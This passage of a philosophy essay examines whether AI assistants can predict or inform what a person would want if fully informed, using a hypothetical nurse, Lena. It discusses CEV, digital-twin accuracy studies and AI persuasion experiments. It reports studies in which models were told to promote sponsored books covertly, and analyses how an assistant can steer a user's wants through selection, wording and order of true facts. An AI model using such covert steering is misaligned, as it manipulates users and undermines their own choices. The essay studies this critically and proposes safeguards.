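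The parliament's drawback is that no single member knows what every life is like. Each member knows one life from the inside and may misjudge how it compares with the others. crazy88 and Muehlhauser accept that this might rule out the parliament as a definition of a person's good, though perhaps not as a method of finding it out. A commenter asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within a person when nobody accepts one as the final way to compare the welfare of different people.

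Someone also has to decide who sits in the parliament. crazy88 and Muehlhauser note that if most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad". The choice of members can change the result even when all of them are sane and have heard the same ten facts. If the AI gave a seat to one Lena for each of the 210 patterns, they would vote 175 to 35 for her to stay. If it seated only the 28 Lenas for whom the last two facts both favored leaving, they would vote 23 to 5 for her to leave.

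The weight of a vote depends partly on what happens if the members can't agree. In Bostrom's original version, as Arbital describes it, a randomly chosen member would then decide. Thomas Cederborg found a serious flaw in this rule. Suppose 99 informed Lenas would each give the actual Lena a life they all value at +1, while one despises her and would give her a life they value at −100. If negotiations fail, the 99 can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would do better to accept an outcome worth nothing, so the hostile member can demand almost everything. Yudkowsky agreed in 2023 that this flaw disqualifies the rule. It also strengthens Sobel's fourth objection, since a single informed self who wished Lena harm could have far more influence than one vote in a hundred.

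### Yudkowsky's replies to Sobel

In the comments under the post, Yudkowsky explained that he wanted a target a machine could compute. Telling a chess program to make "good moves" is useless until someone specifies which positions count as winning. The AI would build a model of how a person decides, separate her values from her beliefs, replace her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and run the model again.

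The method suits the man with the petrol, because only his belief changes and his desire for gin stays the same. It is less clear how it would work for Lena, because the AI would still have to decide how her new beliefs would change her values. Yudkowsky himself expected any accurate model of human decisions to be messy and doubted that a simple substitution would be enough.

Yudkowsky traced the "better off dead" objection to loss aversion. People typically feel a loss 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain, so an informed self might see an ordinary life as a terrible loss. But loss aversion alone doesn't make death look better. If the informed life is worth 100, the actual one 40 and death 0, then doubling the losses from 100 gives −120 for the actual life and −200 for death. The informed self prefers death only if she treats it as an escape from the comparison. Yudkowsky's remedy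 also handles that case. He would have the AI convert such reactions into stable valuations of outcomes, and give the informed self an accurate model of how the actual person would feel. Lena's informed self would then judge her evenings with friends to be as pleasant as Lena finds them.

Discussing the amnesia model, Yudkowsky questioned whether the right verdict on a life is the one a person would give after living it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him any. He would rather judge possible experiences by his present values, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he doesn't yet have. This prevents conditioning and addiction from shaping the verdict, but it leaves the person's existing blind spots in place. Victor's present values, for example, give close friendship no weight. Yudkowsky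 conceded that he had moved this difficulty to another part of the theory without solving it.

### Objections from 2026

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", because what people would want remains the test of whether the AI is right. They would train AI to be competent within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which people can check against something other than anyone's wishes. The difference matters if an informed Lena would approve of the assistant lying to her, perhaps by exaggerating her prospects to get her through the lonely first year. Kazeev and Phan's honesty limit rules out such a lie however much good it does. But the limits don't determine which career is better for her, and the paper leaves contested goals of that kind open.

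*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that human values supply no unique, fixed target, and separates three problems that a predictor would face. The first is deciding what to aim at, such as Lena's instructions, her preferences or her interests. The second is finding out what she wants and what would follow from each choice. The third is that the target may change as she does. Better prediction helps mainly with the second problem.

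*Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a related complaint about attempts to define better objectives "upon reflection", arguing that they still assume a fixed objective whose authority never changes. In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues want AI to support human flourishing, but they warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximize instead of an area in which people shape their own lives. A defender of CEV can answer part of this, since Yudkowsky's AI would leave options open where people's future decisions were unpredictable. It is harder for the defender to account for Lena's say in the matter, since even a correct prediction of her choice doesn't mean she has made it.

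### How well models predict actual answers

How well an AI can predict the actual Lena bears on whether it could predict an informed Lena. Researchers test this kind of prediction with "digital twins", language models that are given extensive information about one person and asked to answer new questions as that person would.

Early results were encouraging. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that built digital twins of over 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, the twins matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when asked again. A second study used over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions and reached 88% on a similar measure.

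Peng and colleagues then gave the second group's twins a harder test. In 19 new preregistered studies, they compared 1,784 of the original participants with their twins on 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Accuracy measures how close a twin's answer is to its human's, so a twin that answers 6 when its human answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers.

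| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly higher than the 0.734 scored by a model with no information about the person, so much of it comes from predicting how people in general answer. Accuracy did not differ to a statistically significant degree between twins given the full record and twins given only 14 demographic facts. The full record did improve the correlation, but only to 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people.

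*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about personality questionnaires. Low average error did not show that a model had captured an individual, and in many setups the models' answers stayed close to population averages. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

Personal information can help more than it did for Peng and colleagues. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) quotes results in which interview-based twins scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, against 0.74 for models that had only demographics, though accuracy on economic games was 0.66. Peng and colleagues suspect that well-known surveys may overlap with the models' training data, which would make those questions easier. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) suggests that the obstacle is identifying which of a person's earlier answers are relevant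 to a new question. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) suggests that how researchers organize the record also matters, since summarizing interviews barely reduced accuracy in one study, but summarizing survey answers reduced it in another. Better methods and newer models may therefore improve on these figures.

### Predicting what patients want

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor" for people who can no longer decide about their own treatment. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, they wanted to survey large numbers of people about their characteristics, values and choices in hypothetical medical situations. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would most likely want.

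Critics objected that a patient's age or religion is a poor substitute for her own values. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes Brian Earp and colleagues' response, a personalized predictor made by fine-tuning a language model on the patient's digital footprint. The twin results give some reason for caution about this proposal, since adding 500 personal answers improved little on predictions from demographics.

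An imperfect predictor could still be better than leaving the decision to relatives. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* cites evidence that relatives often predict a patient's preferences wrongly and find the task very stressful.

Patients' preferences also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. A predictor could match everything a healthy woman said about life on a ventilator and still be wrong about what she would want once on one. Likewise, it could match what Lena now thinks about living in the city and be wrong about what she would think if she were informed.

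### No answer key for the informed self

A researcher can check an AI's predictions of Lena's answers by asking her, but this doesn't test its predictions of what she would want if she were fully informed. The AI could predict every answer she actually gave and still be wrong about her informed wants, because those answers don't establish how her wants would change with far more information.

Suppose Lena's leaning towards leaving is 0.50 before she hears any facts, 0.55 after one and 0.60 after two. One model adds 0.05 for every fact. Another subtracts 0.001 × n(n − 1)(n − 2) from the first model's prediction, where n is the number of facts. Both match all three observations exactly, but after ten facts the first predicts 1.00 and the second predicts 0.28, so they support opposite advice. Even a third fact would hardly separate them, since the models predict 0.65 and 0.644.

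Peng and colleagues found that their twins tended to be "hyper-rational", reasoning more tidily than the people they modeled, and this makes the problem worse. The tidier reasoning is an error in predicting the actual person. But the informed self is supposed to reason better than the actual one, so someone could mistake the error for insight into what the informed self would want.

Researchers could partly test such predictions by having an AI predict how people's wants will change after they learn certain facts, then telling them the facts and checking whether their wants change as predicted. Success would support predictions about small additions to what a person knows, such as whether a nurse would still want a post after learning its pay. However, the researchers would present the facts in a particular order and wording, so a good result would show only that the AI could predict the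 effect of that presentation, not that full information would have the same effect.

If the AI recommends the city because Lena would enjoy it, a hedonist can also check whether people it gives such advice enjoy their lives more. On a full-information account, even if Lena were happy in the city, that wouldn't confirm the prediction, because her informed self might have wanted something else for her.

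### "An informed you would want this"

When an AI tells Lena that an informed version of her would want the research post, it asks her to defer to someone she can't meet. As with Railton's account, she might not want the post, might be unable to come to want it, or might not recognize the advisor as herself. Using an AI adds another reason for doubt, because personal data improved the twins' accuracy so little that "an informed you" may in practice mean "an average nurse of your age".

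She can ask the AI why it made this prediction. If it replies that her ward will probably close within five years, and she then wants to go, she no longer has to rely on the prediction, because she knows the fact and has formed the want herself. The AI is then informing her rather than predicting what she would want. If nothing it can tell her makes the post attractive, she has only the prediction to go on, and that is when she has most reason to distrust it.

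Rosati's second condition gives a test for such predictions. On an ordinary day, Lena would have to care what she would want under the conditions the AI simulated. If the AI reported only its prediction, she couldn't apply this test, because she wouldn't know what it had changed in the simulation.

Yudkowsky sets a stricter limit for human helpers. He writes that they should not extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence, but present assistants' record of prediction is much closer to a human helper's. Lena, unlike the patients in the medical cases, can also speak for herself.

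### Sharing a person's values or her decision

An AI can correctly predict a person's values but still be wrong about what she would decide. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied whether people want an AI advisor to agree with their values or with their decisions. The 121 participants, in the United States and Britain, completed a 21-item questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a stable job or an art residency.

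Each dilemma set two values against each other, and the researchers assumed that a participant favored the option associated with the value she had scored higher. Three AI advisors then replied. One recommended that option and appealed to her higher-scoring value. Another recommended the same option but appealed to the competing value. The third appealed to her higher-scoring value but recommended the opposite option. For instance, if she cared more about friends than achievement, the third advisor might tell her to skip a friend's party because caring for a friend also means not overextending herself.

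When asked which advisor they would consult about a similar dilemma, participants chose the one that shared only their values in 40% of cases, the one that shared both their values and their decision in 31%, and the one that shared only their decision in 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value a view that differs from their own when it rests on values they hold.

A simpler explanation is that participants ignored the reasons and chose an advisor who recommended the option they preferred. Two of the three advisors recommended the option the questionnaire favored, and together they received 60% of the choices. If the participants who preferred that option had split evenly between those two, each would have received 30% and the third advisor 40%. The study didn't ask participants what they would decide. Many of those who chose the third advisor may simply have agreed with its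 recommendation, because their values scores had predicted their decision wrongly. A fourth advisor, recommending the opposite option on the basis of the competing value, would have helped separate these explanations.

In the last part of the study, participants chose advisors for new tasks and could refuse them all. The earlier preference for the third advisor weakened, and no advisor had a reliable lead. Participants refused every advisor in 12% of cases when they would only consult one, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. The consulting and acting figures came from the same six situations, which included replying to an apology and screening job candidates, but the drafting figure came from different tasks. The choices were hypothetical, and participants couldn't see what the advisors would do in the new situations. Even so, many people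 who would ask an AI what to do would not let it act for them, including when it matched both their measured values and the decision those values favored.

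## Using an AI to inform the actual person: selection, wording, order and stopping point

If the assistant gives Lena facts and lets her form her own wants, she doesn't have to trust a prediction about an idealized version of herself whom she will never meet. But she asked her question on a phone one evening, and the assistant may give her only four of its ten facts. It can pick four facts in 210 ways and order each set in 24 ways, so it has 5,040 true presentations to choose from.

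### Four choices

The assistant must choose which facts to include. It could give Lena the four that favor leaving, or any four of the six that favor staying. A fully informed Lena would have every relevant fact, so nobody would have to choose for her. Sobel and Rosati objected that no one person could take in all the facts, and the actual Lena can't.

The assistant also chooses the wording. If 70% of trainees finish, the assistant could tell her that most finish or that three in ten don't. This is Velleman's problem that one fact can be stated accurately in several ways. With two accurate wordings for each fact, the 5,040 presentations become 80,640.

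Its choice of order raises the problem of order-dependence, as when the same two facts leave Lena at 0.32 or 0.68.

The assistant also has to choose when to stop. Suppose it alternates between facts that favor leaving and facts that favor staying, giving Lena Facts 6, 8, 10 and 9 in that order. In the contrast model, if every fact has a strength of 0.2 and she starts at 0.5, her leaning towards leaving moves to 0.60, 0.48, 0.58 and then 0.47. She would want to leave if the assistant stopped after one or three facts, and to stay if it stopped after two or four. This raises again the objection that a fully informed person might keep changing her mind, so a theorist has to say when her verdict counts.

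The same model gives a rough idea of how selection and order combine. Ninety of the 210 selections contain two facts on each side, and for those the last fact determines what Lena wants. Order makes no difference to the other 120, of which 95 make her want to stay and 25 make her want to leave. Altogether, she wants to leave after 1,680 presentations and to stay after 3,360. I invented the strengths, so the exact split means little, but in this model an assistant could lead her to either choice without telling her anything false.

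### From the assistant's choices to Lena's wants

The worry about an AI in the informing role rests on a short argument:

1. Any real process of informing Lena gives her some of the relevant facts, in a particular wording and order, and then ends.
2. What she wants at the end can vary with the selection, the wording, the order and the stopping point.
3. When she learns the facts from an assistant, the assistant makes those choices.
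4. So the assistant partly settles what she ends up wanting.

The first step is hard to deny. The third needs a qualification, because Lena can ask questions. If the assistant doesn't mention her mother, Lena can. But she can only ask about things that occur to her, and she may not know that her ward is likely to close.

The second step is a psychological claim, which the contrast model only illustrates. The best evidence for it comes from experiments in which people got their information from an AI.

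### Experiments with AI-supplied information

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested the effect of order with 278 people in the United States. Each person read descriptions of four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash, and rated how they felt about each one. For each product, they then saw an AI summary of customers' reviews and a set of four reviews, and rated the product after the summary and again after the set of reviews. Some people always saw the summary first, and others always saw the reviews first.

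The summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came first and by about 0.4 points when it came second. The reviews moved them by about the same amount in either position. The contrast model doesn't explain this, since it gives the last source the advantage whenever two sources disagree. Perhaps a summary of reviews has little to add once someone has read a few. People weren't good at noticing the summary's influence. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in about 16% of cases, but it had moved them more than the reviews did in about 28%.

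The products were everyday items that people imagined buying for a friend, so nobody had much at stake. The researchers also edited the summaries to be entirely positive or entirely negative, which real summaries rarely are.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book for themselves from a catalog of about 5,500. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used a search engine that moved sponsored books up the results. Others talked to a language model that either just listed the sponsored books first or was also told to persuade people to choose them.

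| How people found a book | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| AI, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% |
| AI, told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| AI, told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

Position alone therefore had little effect, and the 4.4-point difference between the search engine and the AI that only listed sponsored books first could easily be due to chance. The AI's descriptions of the books mattered much more. It praised nearly every sponsored book and often exaggerated, so this wasn't a test of honest informing. But the praise didn't predict which conversations ended with a sponsored choice. The best predictors were caveats about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. An assistant could play down Lena's present nursing job in the same way, using only true sentences, by giving it one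 line and the research post a paragraph. Salvi and colleagues didn't vary these techniques separately, so they can't say how much each one contributed.

People also seemed to want the books they had chosen. When offered a dollar instead, about a third kept the book, and the share was similar whether or not the AI had tried to persuade them. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share fell by about five percentage points in the groups the AI had tried to persuade. Most of the choices therefore stayed the same when people learned at least one relevant fact, how those choices had come about. This counts against the hope that people will drop a desire once they learn that someone steered them into it.

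An assistant can change the tone of information even if nobody has told it to promote anything. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. On average, the summary's sentiment differed from the original's in about 22% of cases, most often because a positive product review or a negative interview became neutral. About 6% of the summaries relied noticeably on the opening of the text. The models were older and mostly small, another model judged the sentiment, and the researchers did not test whether the changes affected readers. Still, the study suggests that an assistant's maker could influence Lena without wishing to.

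In the largest study on the amount of information, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to language models that tried to change their minds on political issues. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and models told to give facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

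This doesn't quite measure what would happen if Lena's assistant gave her more facts, because every claim in those conversations supported the same side. Six more facts divided evenly between staying and going might largely cancel out. And none of these experiments asked people what sort of life they wanted. But they make the second step of the argument plausible, since people's attitudes and choices shifted with the order, wording and amount of what an AI told them.

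### When better advice leads to a worse decision

The assistant's stopping point can also affect how much Lena finds out for herself. She might have planned to visit the research group to see whether its members are friendly, and might have heard there about a part-time post that would let her come home every weekend. If the assistant tells her, correctly, that they are friendly, she may not go.

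A result from September 2026 shows that this can happen even to someone who responds to the advice perfectly rationally. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, model a person who receives free advice, decides how much more information to pay for, and then acts. They measure the quality of her final decision separately from the effort she spent on it. In their main example, a doctor is deciding whether to treat a patient, and not treating is always worth 0:

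| Kind of patient | Chance | Value of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk, would benefit slightly | 30% | 1 |
| Treatment would do harm | 60% | −3 |
| Severe, would benefit greatly | 10% | 3 |

Treating without tests would be worth −1.2 on average, so the doctor tests first, and her decisions are then worth 0.364 on average. Treating all the severe patients and nobody else would be worth only 0.300, so her tests must also be finding some low-risk patients who would benefit.

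Now suppose an AI tells her, without error, whether the patient is severe. If so, she treats. If not, treatment would do harm in two cases out of three, and the chance of finding a slight benefit no longer justifies testing, so she neither tests nor treats. Her decisions are now worth 0.300 on average, about 18% less than before, although she has better advice and hasn't made a mistake. Testing had been worthwhile because she didn't know whether the patient was severe, but the tests also showed whether treatment would help a patient who wasn't.

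Whether she is worse off depends on whether her effort counts. The effort of testing was equivalent to a loss of 0.244, so after subtracting it she had 0.120 without the AI and has 0.300 with it. Chen and colleagues prove that advice can never leave her worse off overall if effort is measured in the standard way used here, but they also give an example with a different measure in which advice lowers her payoff both before and after effort is subtracted. Decision quality can fall when there are three possibilities to tell apart, but not when there are only two. As the advice becomes more informative, decision quality may fall before it rises. Complete information would remove the problem, since the doctor would have nothing left to find out.

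The model takes the value of each outcome as given, which is reasonable for the patients. For Lena, it fits only the parts of the decision where we can say what she would want from each outcome, such as whether a post with free weekends would suit her better. Her informed wants are supposed to determine the value of the two careers, so we can't use the model to judge whether she has chosen the better one.

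### Declining to hear a fact

Lena might also have good reason to decline information the assistant offers. According to a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, a rational person should never turn down free information before a decision. Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, points out that the theorem assumes the person is certain to respond to the information correctly. He prefers not to know students' names when he grades their papers, because he might give too much weight to George's A last time.

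Suppose Lena thinks she has a 60% chance of finishing the training. Going is worth 10 to her if she finishes and −10 if she doesn't, and staying is worth 0, so going is worth 2 on average. The assistant offers to tell her how a former colleague got on. She thinks good and bad news are equally likely. Good news should raise her chance of finishing to 65%, and bad news should lower it to 55%. Going would still be the better choice after bad news, with an average value of 1, but she knows that bad news might make her panic and stay. If she were sure to panic after bad news, hearing the news would reduce the average value of her decision from 2 to 1.5. Any chance of panicking gives the news a negative expected value, because going is the better choice whether the news is good or bad.

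So giving Lena more facts doesn't always help her. But this reasoning depends on a standard by which her panic is an overreaction, and here the correct odds provide one. If the colleague's story instead made her mind loneliness more, without giving her any false belief, it would be harder to say she had responded wrongly. She could object to this change by her current standards, but after hearing the story she might think those standards took loneliness too lightly.

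### What a biased assistant changes

A defender of a full-information account can accept all of this and still deny that the assistant affects what is good for Lena. Her good depends on what she *would* want if she were fully informed, and telling the actual Lena four facts doesn't change that. On this view, an assistant that never mentions her mother may lead Lena to want the wrong thing, but it harms only her ability to find what is good for her.

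This is right about many cases. An assistant could make Lonnie long for milk by giving him true facts about calcium, but clear liquids would still be better for him. It also explains why bias matters on a full-information account, because if a person's actual wants determined her good, she could never be misled about it.

However, the reply assumes that there is a definite fact about what Lena would want. If she would want to leave after some complete and accurate presentations and to stay after others, the account permits both answers, so the assistant can't be hiding the right one from her. Suppose a will leaves a niece "one of my two paintings". An executor who gives her the landscape hasn't misread the will, but he has decided which painting she gets. In the same way, the assistant's choices can determine which life Lena wants, and no further information would show that it had picked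 the wrong one.

Whether this also settles what is good for Lena depends on how the theorist treats the undecided cases. He can say that it remains indeterminate whether leaving is good for her, even after she has heard the facts and wants to go. The assistant has then determined what she wants, and probably how she lives, but not what is good for her. Or he can let her actual wants decide. This has some appeal, because if the facts permit either life, Lena seems to be the right person to choose. But if the assistant's maker sells the training course, and the assistant mentioned the disease last for that reason, the sales strategy would help to make leaving good for her. I find the first answer easier to believe. Even on the second, the assistant could only choose among lives that her informed wants already permit, so no presentation would make the petrol good for anyone.

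### Years of advice

An assistant can also change the person the theorist idealizes, and this doesn't depend on any indeterminacy. Suppose Lena has asked the same assistant how to spend her free evenings since she was twenty. It has always mentioned books and long walks before choirs and football, and by thirty-five she has come to like being alone. The days at a screen now suit her. Given every relevant fact, this Lena may well want the research post, though she would not have wanted it if the assistant had put choirs first. On Railton's account, her tastes are among the facts that make things good for her, so by changing them the assistant has changed what is good for her as well as what she knows about it.

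Some evidence suggests that small influences can last in this way. *Constructive Alignment* cites research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, particularly if their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Lena's wish to stay is mild, so the effect of an early nudge could grow through the choices it led to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes an experiment in which people said whether they would rather share their feelings with an AI or a person, but didn't always get the partner they had chosen. Talking to the AI shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it. The experiment tested only a single conversation, though, so it doesn't show what fifteen years of conversations would do.

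How far repeated advice can move someone depends on how quickly each effect fades. In the political experiments, about 40% of a conversation's immediate effect remained a month later. Suppose a monthly conversation moves someone by 10 points each time. If each effect keeps fading at that rate, the total never exceeds about 17 points. If the remaining 40% is permanent, the lasting effect grows by 4 points a month and reaches 40 in ten months. Hackenburg and Tappin's team didn't follow people long enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

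A theorist can reply that this kind of change is ordinary. Parents, friends and home towns affect what suits people, and music may be good for someone who learned the piano as a child in a way it wouldn't otherwise have been. Hedonists have to accept something similar, because advice can change what a person enjoys. But they can still ask which of the two possible Lenas has the more enjoyable life. If the standard is informed wants instead, each Lena's informed self may favor her own way of living.

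We could partly solve this problem by using Sidgwick's idea of consulting the person before a choice has changed her. We could ask whether Lena at twenty, fully informed, would have wanted to become so solitary. This works well for a single large change, such as a course of conditioning, but less well for fifteen years of small suggestions, because there is no obvious moment to ask. On any given evening, Lena has already been through all the evenings before it, and going back to the first one would give her twenty-year-old self authority over the rest of her life.

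### Doctors, teachers and search engines

Human informants also choose what to tell people, how to word it, in what order and when to stop. *Constructive Alignment* describes the classic finding that people favor a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than its death rate, although both give the same information. If an assistant's choices settled a person's good whenever they affected her wants, a doctor could likewise make an operation good for a patient by quoting the survival rate, which hardly anyone would believe.

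Doctors seem different partly because most patients, if informed, would want the same main things. Nearly everyone wants to live and be free of pain, so a doctor who frames the figures badly usually only makes it harder for the patient to get what is good for her. But if two treatments work equally well and one risks the patient's voice while the other risks her sight, the doctor is in much the same position as Lena's assistant.

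Teachers are a better comparison for the effects of long-term advice, because they spend years trying to change what their pupils care about. But a child also has parents, friends and other teachers, and they don't all emphasize the same things. If ten advisers each chose at random whether to end on an encouraging or a discouraging fact, all ten would end on the same kind only about once in 500 times. An assistant that always ends on an encouraging fact will do so whether Lena asks about her career, her mother or her evenings. It may also do this with everyone else who uses it, in which case asking a friend who consulted it won't help her much.

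A traditional search engine ranks pages but doesn't rewrite them, and the user decides which to open and when to stop reading. In the eBook experiment, moving from search to conversation had little effect until the AI tried to persuade people. The important difference is therefore that an assistant writes the descriptions, not just that it talks. Search engines that put an AI summary above their results have some of the same influence.

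An AI can also supply far more information than a person can in the same time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including elite competitive debaters. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies that averaged 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. Even after the debaters practiced against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, it moved opinion by 4.1 points more than they did. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared. So its advantage over a very good human informant seems to lie mainly in how much it can say, which it controls by selecting what to include and when to stop.

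Evidence on how AI affects what people do with their money is mixed. In the last of those experiments, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. But *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with 572 people in which some served as advisers and the others decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to charity if they won. They discussed the decision with ChatGPT, with one of the human advisers or with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they gave. One likely reason for the different results is that the first AI was meant to raise money and the second to advise. If so, an assistant's effect on what Lena wants may depend more on its makers' instructions than on its being an AI.

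## Rules that could keep the assistant from deciding the result

If an assistant's influence depends largely on its makers' instructions, the makers could instruct it to leave the result to Lena. Such a rule would have to limit the assistant's control over which facts she hears, how it words and orders them, and when it stops presenting them. Some possible rules come from ordinary good practice in giving advice, and others from research on how AI changes what people want.

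### Vary the order and report what stays the same

The assistant can't erase Lena's memory between rounds, but it could go through the ten facts twice, a week apart. On the first evening it would give the four facts that favor leaving and then the six that favor staying. On the second it would start with the six. In the contrast model, moving a fact later always strengthens her final leaning toward the option it favors, so the first order leaves her leaning most toward staying and the second most toward leaving. If she started from the same point each time and wanted the same thing after both, she would want it after every other order too.

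With every fact at a strength of 0.2, she moves from 0.5 to 0.21 on the first evening and, if the facts keep their full effect, to 0.61 on the second. She wants to stay after one evening and to go after the other, so the assistant would report that the facts don't settle the matter. It could still report that she preferred a flat-share to living alone both times.

This rule applies the idea of counting only wants that hold under every order of the facts. It doesn't address which facts the assistant selects or how it words them. For example, the assistant could present the other nine facts in every possible order and still never mention Lena's mother.

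The assistant would also do better to show Lena the conflict than to hide it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses people who judge the same case about who should receive a kidney more than once and don't always give the same answer. One suggestion in the paper is that an AI follow their current preferences while pointing out the inconsistencies. If Lena learns that she wanted to stay last Tuesday and to go this Tuesday, she can at least ask herself what changed.

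The nearest experimental evidence is about shopping. Wang and colleagues found that putting the AI summary first strengthened its effect on what people intended to buy and how they felt about the products. That suggests a simpler rule of letting Lena read nurses' own accounts before the assistant summarizes them. The summary would then probably influence her less, but someone would still have to choose the accounts. The experiment also didn't test whether the order in which people get the same information affects how well they decide.

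### Answer her questions and list the omissions

Suppose Lena asks what the research post pays. The assistant tells her, then adds that it has information about rents, completion rates, working conditions, the future of her ward, her mother's likely needs and the experience of other nurses. Letting her choose what to hear next and when to stop answers much of the worry about the assistant making those choices for her, as does listing topics she might not have thought to ask about.

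The wording of the list may also influence her, though. "Your mother's likely needs" may upset her before she has learned anything, while she may overlook "local care services". Her wish to stay may also guide her questions, as it might guide Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy if she ran it herself. The list should also come early, because she may not revise a choice she has already made. In the eBook experiment, most people kept their choice after learning which books were sponsored.

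A stricter version would forbid the assistant to say anything Lena hadn't asked for, but this would also stop it from volunteering corrections to her factual mistakes. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which scores how well AI assistants support human agency, deducts three points from a reply that uses subtle tactics, such as unsolicited counterarguments, to steer a user away from a value she has stated. Under a separate heading, it deducts seven points for saying nothing about a user's factual mistake and ten for repeating the mistake as fact.

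Suppose Lena says that loyalty to her ward comes first, and that the ward is safe for years. Telling her that the ward will probably close would correct a mistake, but it would also give her an unsolicited argument for leaving. The assistant should probably tell her, because the closure affects what loyalty to the ward would involve, not whether loyalty matters. But the case shows that "don't steer" and "don't leave her mistaken" can conflict. The benchmark also scores what assistants write, not what users then want, so a high score wouldn't show that Lena had made up her own mind.

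### Let her approve each step

The assistant could instead ask permission before giving each piece of information. Before describing how lonely other nurses found the first year, it would say what it was about to describe and why, and Lena could decline. Afterwards it would ask whether she thought any change in what she wanted was an improvement. This rule answers the alienation complaint better than a prediction about an informed self does, because it relies on the approval of Lena as she is.

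But by the time Lena approves the tenth step, the first nine have already changed her. Suppose we could score her liking for company out of 100, and she would accept any change of 5 points but refuse a change of 50. Ten approved steps could take her from 80 to 30, although she would have refused that change at the start. The assistant could check the total change against what she said on the first evening, but then her views that evening could block every large change of mind, including the good ones.

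She also can't refuse an influence she doesn't notice. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which chatbots tried to make people judge violations of moral norms more strictly or more leniently. The changes in their judgments lasted at least two weeks. Participants rated the persuasive chatbots about as likable and convincing as neutral ones, which the paper presents as a sign that the persuasion went largely unnoticed. That evidence is indirect, since someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something without rating it any differently.

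An AI may even affect what Lena thinks her values are. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) describes a study in which people compared a chart of the values they had reported with a chart of the values a language model had inferred. The model came within one point of their own ratings 63.6% of the time, and 5 of the 20 participants preferred its chart to theirs. Those five may have learned something true about themselves, but if Lena judges each step by values the assistant has described to her, her approval is a weaker check on the assistant.

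*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, sets out criteria that could help tell good changes in a user from bad ones afterwards. A user who pushes back, reaches a position that fits her deeper commitments and says "I've decided" shows signs of legitimate development. A user who later says that the AI talked her into a moral position shows signs of distortion. The criteria sensibly require explicit evidence that the AI caused the change, so regret alone isn't enough. But they detect only influence that the user comes to resent. If years of suggestions had made Lena fond of solitude, she would probably feel sure of that preference, and the criteria would miss the influence.

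The condition that London and Mohseni place on working out one's values gives a test that doesn't wait for regret:

> U₀(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

Let A be going to the city, and let U₀(A) be how much Lena values that now. On reflection she might distinguish between living there in a flat-share and living there alone, and u₁ and u₂ are the values she would then give these options. The chance that going would mean a flat-share is q, and E is the average over the possible results of her reflection. Suppose she values going at 2 and staying at 3. She expects to value the flat-share at 6 and living alone at −2, and q is one half. The average is 2, the same as the value she gives going now, so the condition holds. She still gains from reflecting, because she can then choose the flat-share, which is worth more to her than staying.

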